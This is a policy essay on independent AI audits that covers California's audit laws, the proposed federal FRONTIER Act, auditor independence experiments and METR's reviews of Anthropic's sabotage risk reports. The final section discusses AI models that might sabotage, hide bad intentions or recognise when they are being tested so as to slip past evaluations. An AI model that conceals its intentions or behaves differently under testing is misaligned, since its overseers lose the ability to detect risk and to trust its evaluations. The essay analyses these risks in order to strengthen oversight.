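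A rule that protected all secret audits, or one that exposed them all, would therefore be hard to justify on these grounds. These models also don't show how many extra AI tests privilege would produce. The gain is uncertain, while applicants and users lose evidence they might need to avoid harm or claim compensation for it.

A narrower option is to require the test and have the company send the full result in confidence to a regulator, as signatories of the EU Code do. The company then can't avoid bad results by not testing, and the auditor's findings reach someone who can act on them. But a regulator can keep a report from the public more easily than from a court, so companies may still fear that plaintiffs will obtain it. A safe harbour, which New York's employers lacked, would reduce that fear but would also make it harder for people who have been harmed to use the audit as evidence.

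## California's audit laws and the federal FRONTIER Act

New York City gave employers no legal protection for publishing an audit, and some paid for one and then hid it. California doesn't require AI companies to hire an auditor, but under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit may help them in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to get outside audits and would give them no legal protection in return.

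### What California regulates

The California law that regulates AI auditors applies to "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for its AI to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Another California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an auditor who checks whether a developer has the controls its framework describes is probably doing a covered audit. A virologist who tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon may not be, because that test measures the model rather than the company's controls. The tests that reveal most about a developer's worries could therefore fall outside the law.

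From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with California's Government Operations Agency may offer, sell or conduct covered audits. The agency will publish each auditor's name, accreditations and methods, and the California laws it audits against. People can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules or refer it to the Attorney General.

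The other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), adds a voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to the same agency to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government approves to assess AI systems. Applicants must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June draft that would also have created a commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The final law drops the commission and mainly sets criteria for auditors, so California could approve IVOs without first deciding how safe a model should be.

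Newsom brought some deadlines forward on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The registry must open in 2027 instead of by 2029, but the summary gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers' offices and have them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

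### How independent the auditor must be

A registered auditor can't accept a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee alone doesn't count as such an interest. Auditors can't review their own work, so a consultant that designed a developer's monitoring system can't later audit it. The consultant might still be able to audit something else for the same developer.

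For 12 months after leaving a company, a former employee can't work on a covered audit of anything for which they had material responsibility there. Auditors also can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft would have stopped them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. Auditors can now apply as soon as the audit ends, so those who want to work for a frontier developer have a reason to make a good impression during the audit.

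IVOs may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from "operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses. The EU Code's definition also rules out financial dependence, whereas SB 813 requires only that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement. Unless the agency sets a stricter limit, an IVO could earn most of its income from one developer and argue that it still qualifies.

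Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

An audit report must state the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest ways to fix each problem where appropriate. It must also describe whether the company followed its own safety standards, where these fall within the scope. The auditor must list anything in scope that it didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. A reader can therefore see whether the developer withheld records, but not which questions the developer kept out of the scope.

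### Who finds out about an audit

The only party the auditor must give its report to is the company that hired it. Neither law requires anyone to send the report to the state, publish it or disclose that an audit took place. The registry lists auditors but not their clients. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods, governance and relevant sources of funding, but this report doesn't include a list of clients either. An official might spot a very large client among the funding sources but would be unlikely to learn about a single contract.

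Leakage to the public therefore depends mostly on the developer and its contract with the auditor. An earlier draft of AB 1405 generally prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information. The final law omits that prohibition, so a developer that wants secrecy has to negotiate it in the contract. The law protects an auditor's employees if they report their firm for breaking the registration rules, but not if they warn the public that a client's model is dangerous.

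Nobody has to report an unfavourable or abandoned audit either. A developer that learns from early meetings that the result will be poor could end the contract and hire another auditor, and AB 1405 doesn't require it to tell the new one. Auditors must keep their reports and the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years, which could help a plaintiff who later seeks them in court. But an audit that ended early may have no report or results to keep, and a developer whose lawyers arranged the audit may claim privilege.

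### What a court may infer

SB 813 states that in a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The legal summary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

However, the wording doesn't require the audit to have a good result. A plaintiff could argue that a poor audit is also relevant, because it shows that the developer knew about a fault and released the model anyway. The law also leaves unclear which audits qualify. It directs the agency to consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, but doesn't explain what makes an audit standard "identified" or state that an IVO has to carry out the audit.

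SB 813 doesn't address what a court should infer if a developer had no audit. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have hired an auditor. The developer could reply that SB 813 expressly doesn't require an audit as a condition of doing business, and that failing to meet one of its standards doesn't create liability by itself.

Investors may react sooner. The summary on Mondaq advises them to ask further questions if a company has no record of an audit, and advises developers to document their decision either way. News coverage could also affect what people infer from a developer's choice. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are compulsory. A reader who believed this might suspect a developer without an audit of breaking the law, and would learn nothing from another developer's decision to commission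 one.

### How a legal reward changes the message

Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered developers more legal protection. In the first draft that dealt with AI, a developer could defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved body had certified its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence.

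A legal reward gives developers a reason to commission audits whatever they believe about the risk. In the earlier example, developers privately rated 20 of 100 models as high-risk and commissioned audits mostly when they were worried, so news of an audit raised an observer's estimate that a model was rated high-risk from 20% to 43%. Suppose a valuable legal defence persuades developers to commission audits for 19 of the 20 high-risk models and 76 of the other 80. The estimate then stays at 20% whether a model is audited (19 of 95) or not (1 of 5).

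The reward won't attract worried developers if they expect a bad report to help plaintiffs more than the audit helps the developers. Suppose they commission audits for only 12 of the 20 high-risk models, while 76 of the 80 other models are still audited. With 88 of the 100 models audited, a developer without an audit stands out. An unaudited model then has a 67% chance of being high-risk (8 of 12), compared with 14% for an audited model (12 of 88).

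The size of the reward also affects who commissions an audit. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and losing a lawsuit would cost a developer $200 million. A confident developer that puts its chance of losing such a lawsuit at 5% has an expected loss of $10 million, while a worried one that puts the chance at 20% has an expected loss of $40 million.

A developer's decision to buy an audit can reveal more about its beliefs when the legal reward is weak. If a $2 million audit halves the chance of losing, it saves the confident developer $5 million on average and the worried one $20 million. Both would buy it, so the purchase reveals nothing. If the audit reduces the chance by only a tenth, it saves them $1 million and $4 million. Only the worried developer then has a legal reason to buy it, so hiring an auditor is a bad sign about its model.

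California's final wording looks closer to the weak reward, though nobody can estimate its value until courts apply it. The example also assumes the audit would help both developers equally in court. If the auditor were likely to find the worried developer's problem and leave a record of it, that developer might skip the audit too.

A strong reward hides what developers believe, but it also makes a favourable report worth more to a company whose model doesn't deserve one. In the example, the worried developer could gain $20 million by finding an auditor willing to approve its model.

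### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

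The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two duties that depend on a developer's size. A large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an outside audit every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO to assess it continuously. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and lenient and strict IVOs could disagree about that.

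Under this bill, a developer's size would explain why it had an auditor, so outsiders would learn little about its beliefs from the fact that it had one. They would also see more of the results. IVOs would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer couldn't suppress a bad one. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

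The rule for annual compliance audits is looser, because the developer doesn't have to publish anything until it receives the report. The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to announce that it dismissed an auditor before the report was ready, though the developer would still need another auditor to complete that year's audit.

The reporting schedule would also leak some information. An IVO must report at least every six months but can report more often if it considers the risks more serious, so anyone who saw a developer publish a report every two months could infer that its IVO was concerned. An IVO must also send a supplemental report within seven days if it decides that its earlier approval is no longer valid. The bill requires the developer to publish the regular reports but not the supplemental ones, so the government would learn about that change before the public.

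The government could also order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident. News of such an order would reveal the government's concern, but not necessarily the developer's. The developer's choice of IVO might reveal its own beliefs. Picking one known for strictness would suggest confidence, and switching shortly before a report was due would suggest trouble. The bill sets no limit on switching, although later regulations could.

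The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. In Melumad and Thoman's model of borrowers and auditors, the threat of damages helped keep the auditor honest. The bill would largely remove that threat. Immunity might persuade more firms to enter the market, since a small non-profit could never pay for a disaster, but the government would then be mainly responsible for deterring careless IVOs.

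The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. AB 1405 and SB 813 might partly survive, because they regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire them.

### Would competing verifiers be strict enough?

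Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored SB 813 and welcomed the FRONTIER Act. It states that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists AI safety groups among SB 813's supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can write rules, so any tests prescribed by law would soon be out of date. Fathom wants the government to set the goal, which in the federal bill is adequate protection against catastrophic risk, and let licensed organisations compete to find better ways of checking whether it is met. A verifier that discovered a more reliable test could use it without waiting for a new law.

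In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that this competition would discourage IVOs from doing more than the government's minimum. Developers want approval quickly and cheaply, and an IVO that did more would take longer, cost more and lose clients to less demanding rivals.

Scholl's main precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate how safe the packages were. If an agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agency would lose that business immediately, whereas penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Regulators had certified the agencies, much as they would license IVOs, but this didn't prevent the problem.

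This is a form of auditor shopping, and it can work even if no individual auditor is dishonest. If an auditor correctly fails 90% of unsafe models, a developer with an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly try up to three equally strict auditors whose mistakes are unrelated, that chance rises to about 27%. Lenient auditors make this easier and attract repeat business. Neither of California's laws requires anyone to disclose an abandoned audit, so a developer could make these attempts without reporting them.

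Scholl describes how the rating market failed but doesn't measure how often banks switched agencies or how much switching inflated the ratings. The banks had many packages to sell, which gave the agencies constant chances to compete for their business. A frontier developer might change its IVO only occasionally, though losing one of its few clients could hurt an IVO more than losing a bank hurt a rating agency.

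Customers may not demand strict auditors either. Scholl points out that people who buy a building want it to meet fire standards because they don't want it to burn down. But someone who buys an AI service may prefer a developer that spends less on compliance and more on features, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

If developers were assigned to IVOs at random, they couldn't choose lenient ones, and their IVO would no longer reveal anything about their beliefs. But Scholl notes that random assignment would remove the competition that Fathom expects to improve testing. An IVO would have less reason to invest in a better method if doing so couldn't attract clients. The government could instead reward good methods when it granted or renewed licences, but officials would then have to judge the methods themselves.

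Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate. The federal bill would require revocation if models that an IVO had verified posed an unacceptably high catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

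That threat works only if officials detect poor assessments early and are willing to act. Scholl argues that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. He notes that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Revoking an IVO's licence could be just as difficult if few others were qualified to take its clients.

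The FRONTIER Act would give officials ways to find bad assessments before a disaster. They would receive every IVO report, could order a second assessment to check the findings, and could revoke an IVO's licence if it didn't follow the methods it had promised to use. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report each year on the IVOs' capacity and independence. These powers answer part of Scholl's objection, since the rating agencies were penalised only after the damage. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and an IVO could follow its approved methods while resolving every doubtful question in the client's favour.

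California's version of this check is weaker because the state agency doesn't routinely receive IVOs' reports. The agency can withdraw approval from an IVO that has serious conflicts of interest or issues misleading reports, but it would have to rely on complaints to learn of these problems, and the client is unlikely to complain about an audit that was too lenient.

Publishing the findings would let other experts look for such leniency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic that would require developers to have an outside evaluator review their risk reports and publish the review. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish criticism, including of the developer's conduct during the review.

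## Two experiments on how being hired changes an expert's findings

California's laws and the FRONTIER Act all let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Two experiments outside AI measured how much experts' findings can depend on who hires them. One involved factories in India, and the other psychologists who assess sex offenders for American courts.

### Polluting plants that chose their own auditors

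In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost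 an estimated 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

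The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 73% of dust readings from boiler chimneys as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The auditors had reported 7% of readings above the limit, and the colleges reported 59%.

The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. If their readings had clustered just below the limit because plants cleaned up only as much as the law requires, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. The auditors even reported too much dust at some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a typical passing figure was cheaper than measuring a low one.

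### What changed when someone else chose the auditor

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all pollution readings as within the limit. Where the researchers assigned the auditor, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Assigned auditors still misreported some results, putting 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

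The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms audited plants under both, and they were less likely to pass the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants with assigned auditors responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Part of this gap came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up most had been far above it.

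How the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to act on them. An honest AI audit might also change little if nobody is prepared to act on a bad result.

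The experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved alone, because the researchers introduced it together with central payment and repeat measurements. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could have kept the higher fee and done no more work, or passed part of the fee back to the plant. A reputation for leniency would still have won auditors clients if they had not been randomly assigned.

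There is some weaker evidence about the reform's individual parts. When the accuracy bonuses began, assigned auditors' pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old system. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks. The checks and bonuses may therefore have caused much of the improvement in Gujarat, which matters to anyone who cites it as a reason to assign AI auditors at random.

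Those checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. A second team can measure dust at the same chimney with the same equipment, and a second evaluator can rerun a fixed list of questions on the same model. But when experts spend two weeks trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack, the result depends on their skill, so two honest teams may disagree. A bonus for matching the second team could then encourage evaluators to use the usual method, even if a new one would find more.

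### Opposing experts with the same case files

Some American states can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end if a court considers them too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to assess the risk. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes real cases in which both sides' experts scored the same offenders for psychopathic traits. Prosecution experts gave average scores of about 24 out of 40, and defence experts about 18.

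Lawyers may have caused that gap by hiring experts who already leaned their way. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether being hired also matters. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

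According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two standard assessment tools to experts who agreed to come back weeks later and score files for $100 each. A retired lawyer then gave each group a 15-minute talk, posing as a prosecutor to one half and as a defence lawyer to the other. Only four participants guessed that the job was a deception.

One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires a lot of judgement, for example about whether an offender is superficially charming. On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about 3 points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than 6 points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary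 scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

The other tool, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending and leaves less to the examiner's judgement. Its scores shifted in the same direction, but not as far. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files.

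Scores also varied widely within each group. On one file, PCL-R scores ran from about 12 to 35 among prosecution experts and from about 17 to 34 among defence experts, so no one could tell from a single score whether the expert who gave it was biased. The experts couldn't tell whether they were biased themselves, and generally thought that other kinds of experts were more at risk. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and experienced experts suspected beginners. An auditor's sincere assurance that a client has had no influence is likewise weak evidence, because the auditor may not be able to tell.

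Both groups received the same pay regardless of the scores they gave. But the lawyer hinted at future work if the consultation went well, so the hope of more work may have contributed to the gap. The lawyer also told each group what its side wanted the court to understand. The prosecution's experts, for example, heard that the offenders it brought to trial were unusually likely to reoffend. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing who the client was from the effect of hearing the client's view.

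Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, came closer to ruling out money as an explanation. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse after reading a letter from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The participants knew it was a study and received a small voucher or course credit, so they had no real client to please.

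The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. But when the experts listed the evidence they found most compelling, those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. This difference was only just statistically significant. If AI auditors behave similarly, a report's overall rating could look neutral even though its choice of evidence favours the client.

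### Payment and expectation need different remedies

Payment can lead an auditor to misreport its findings or avoid looking for problems, because an honest report could lose it the next contract. Even without that pressure, an auditor that knows what the client hopes to hear can sincerely reach a more favourable conclusion. The false passes in Gujarat look mostly like a payment problem, since auditors were charging less than the measurements cost. The gap between psychologists on opposing sides looks more like an effect of expectation, although the hint of future work means payment may also have played a part.

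The way to keep payment from biasing an auditor is to stop the client from rewarding a favourable result. A third party can choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee, which also prevents auditor shopping. Repeat measurements also help, because they make it riskier to invent a result. A developer that pays its evaluators directly, as Anthropic has done, can reward them with another contract even if the fee is fixed.

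Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove the effect of expectations if they still heard what result the developer hoped for before starting work. Palo Alto University suggests that psychologists score a case, where possible, before they learn which side referred it. An AI auditor usually has to know whose model it is testing, but it may not need to know who asked for the test or what result they expect. A third party could write the instructions and give separate reviewers the model's answers without naming the developer.

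Fixed scoring rules may also limit bias, as the smaller gap on the Static-99R suggests. But structure alone doesn't reliably prevent it. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare rival explanations in a table, and this made no significant difference to the evidence they chose.

Assignment by a regulator may also replace one client's expectations with another's. If the regulator writes to an auditor that officials are worried about hacking, the auditor could lean towards finding a hacking risk, much as the psychologists leaned towards the prosecution. Sending every auditor the same neutral instructions would reduce that danger. It would also prevent an unusually worded letter from revealing what officials suspected.

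A lottery also can't correct for who puts their name forward. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about capital cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not for the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than the psychologists who would work for anyone. People who think frontier AI should not be built might similarly refuse to assess it, and even a fair lottery would then draw from a list that excluded them.

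### What assignment hides from the auditor

When a developer hires an auditor directly, the auditor learns that the developer wanted an audit and chose this firm. In Gujarat, an assigned auditor learned neither thing about the plant, because the law required the audit and the auditor was picked at random. The auditor could therefore start work without wondering whether the owner was worried or confident.

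Assigning auditors at random hides much less of what the client privately believes if the client still decides whether to have an audit. Suppose the developers in the earlier example, who commissioned audits mostly when they were worried, now request them from a public body that picks the auditor by lottery. The requests still cover 42 models, including 18 that developers privately rate as high-risk. Each auditor can therefore estimate a 43% chance that its model is one of the 18, the same as if the developer had contacted the auditor directly.

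In that case, the lottery hides only what the developer would have revealed by its choice of firm. An auditor known for testing hacking skills could no longer infer that the developer had picked it for that reason. It might still guess the developer's concern from the date of the request or the questions it received.

The public body could hide the requests by mixing them with audits that nobody requested. If it added a random half of the remaining models, an auditor who couldn't tell which developers had asked would put the chance at 27%, as with the earlier lottery. If it had every model audited, being assigned to one would reveal nothing. The body would still know who had made a request, so developers would have to trust it to keep that secret.

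Even a legal requirement can leave some room for choice. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group in Gujarat submitted no audit report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, while others risked the penalty. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that didn't submit. A missing report could therefore be a sign of heavy pollution, even though the audit was mandatory.

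### A common fund for AI assessors

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, from $19 billion to $100 billion, a company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they describe as similar in scale to the average audit fee of a large American listed company.

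An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve testing methods and rotate assessors who had worked with one company for a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund by bringing in its members and providing the initial funding.

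This would largely remove a single developer's power to reward a lenient assessor. An assessor might still depend indirectly on a developer that supplied a third of the fund's money, but that developer couldn't send the money to a rival assessor. The developers together would have more power, because they could shrink a voluntary fund after a run of critical reports, and its managers might try to avoid that. A compulsory levy would be safer, though legislators would have to pass it.

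The plan also includes a version of the Gujarat checks. Koivula and Tlaie call for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important work. Reviewing a report is a weaker check than repeating the tests without warning, because a reviewer may not notice that an assessor skipped a measurement or chose an easy one. The fund could pay for some repeat tests, especially where the result doesn't depend much on the tester's skill.

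Paying for assessments from a pooled fund would not by itself hide why each one was happening. If the fund assessed every major release, an assessor would learn nothing from getting the job. But if developers had to apply when they wanted help, the assessor would learn the same thing as if the developer had hired it directly, and the fund's staff would learn it too. A worried developer might then be more reluctant to apply, particularly if its competitors advised the fund.

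### Too few evaluators to draw from

The main practical objection to assigning AI evaluators is that there are so few of them. In Gujarat, 42 private audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. The EU's AI Office found only 20 organisations to invite to its workshop on evaluators, and they do not all do the same work. If, hypothetically, 4 of the 20 could test for biological risks and 2 of those had recently worked for the developer, only 2 would be left for the lottery.

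A lottery can also send a weaker team than the developer would have chosen. Suppose one evaluator catches 90% of dangerous models and two others catch 60% each. Choosing among the three by lottery would catch 70% on average, which is better than letting a developer pick the most lenient firm but worse than letting a worried developer hire the best one. A fund that assigned evaluators on merit could avoid this loss, but the best evaluator couldn't take every job, so someone would have to decide which models needed it most.

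A new evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor has to invest a lot in getting to know a client, as in financial auditing. But long assignments give the auditor more time to grow close to the client, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want rotation. One compromise would be a non-renewable term of several years, so that the auditor couldn't earn an extension by being agreeable.

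Better pay might attract more evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat competed to join a scheme that paid almost twice the usual price, but they were already certified. New AI evaluators would need rarer skills, and many people with those skills work for the developers. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors who come from AI companies may still hold shares in them. A fund that hired quickly could therefore end the evaluators' dependence on fees but bring in people with a different financial interest.

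Independence from the audited company also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will ask the right questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, regularly tested facial recognition software. According to Raji and colleagues, it did not measure how results differed between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had published their own audit. For years it had missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

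## METR's review of Anthropic's own risk report

Since 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly asked METR to review reports in which Anthropic's staff estimate how likely its models are to help cause a catastrophe. METR can read the company's private risk belief in the report, so it doesn't have to infer it from the request. The danger is that METR's own estimate drifts towards the company's. Hiding the company's view from METR would be hard, because that view is what METR has to review.

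### How the first review came about

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and described itself as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and on the passages Anthropic planned to cut. Such reviews are still largely at Anthropic's discretion, since the 2026 version of its policy promises only to work towards them, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

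METR doesn't charge for this work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, donations fund METR, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic therefore can't reward a lenient review with a bigger fee, but it could withdraw access that METR would struggle to replace.

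Social ties may also affect METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. These ties don't prove that METR has softened any finding, and METR has published plenty of criticism, but readers can't see the criticisms a reviewer decided not to make.

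### What METR saw that the public did not

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other private material, including an internal review by a separate Anthropic team, sample data from safety tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of its danger thresholds.

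METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR could publish the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which reviewers read for signs of bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor that had avoided internal evidence to protect its judgement would have been unlikely to catch this.

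METR had less success in checking whether Anthropic's answers were honest, and a developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, so Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them and others in private. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into each new model.

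METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly objected that Anthropic was too confident in its own tests, because a model might hide simple bad intentions or recognise that it was being tested. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic fixed many of them before the final version, which listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues.

### Agreement on the risk, doubts about the evidence

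Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, went through a similar process in early 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and read five passages that were not public. After METR shared a draft of its review, Anthropic revised the report, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions of the report. METR (2026) recommends reading the earlier review because it assesses the report as Anthropic first sent it.

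Publishing both versions shows which criticisms Anthropic answered in its report, but METR dropped others for reasons that readers can't check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) labels some points as resolved in private correspondence. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why the new model refused fewer AI safety research tasks. It withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but readers never learned the explanation.

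Private information didn't always help Anthropic. The company told METR that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more concerned that other experiments contained undetected errors.

A few weeks later, METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the true chance could have been anywhere from 0% to 50%.

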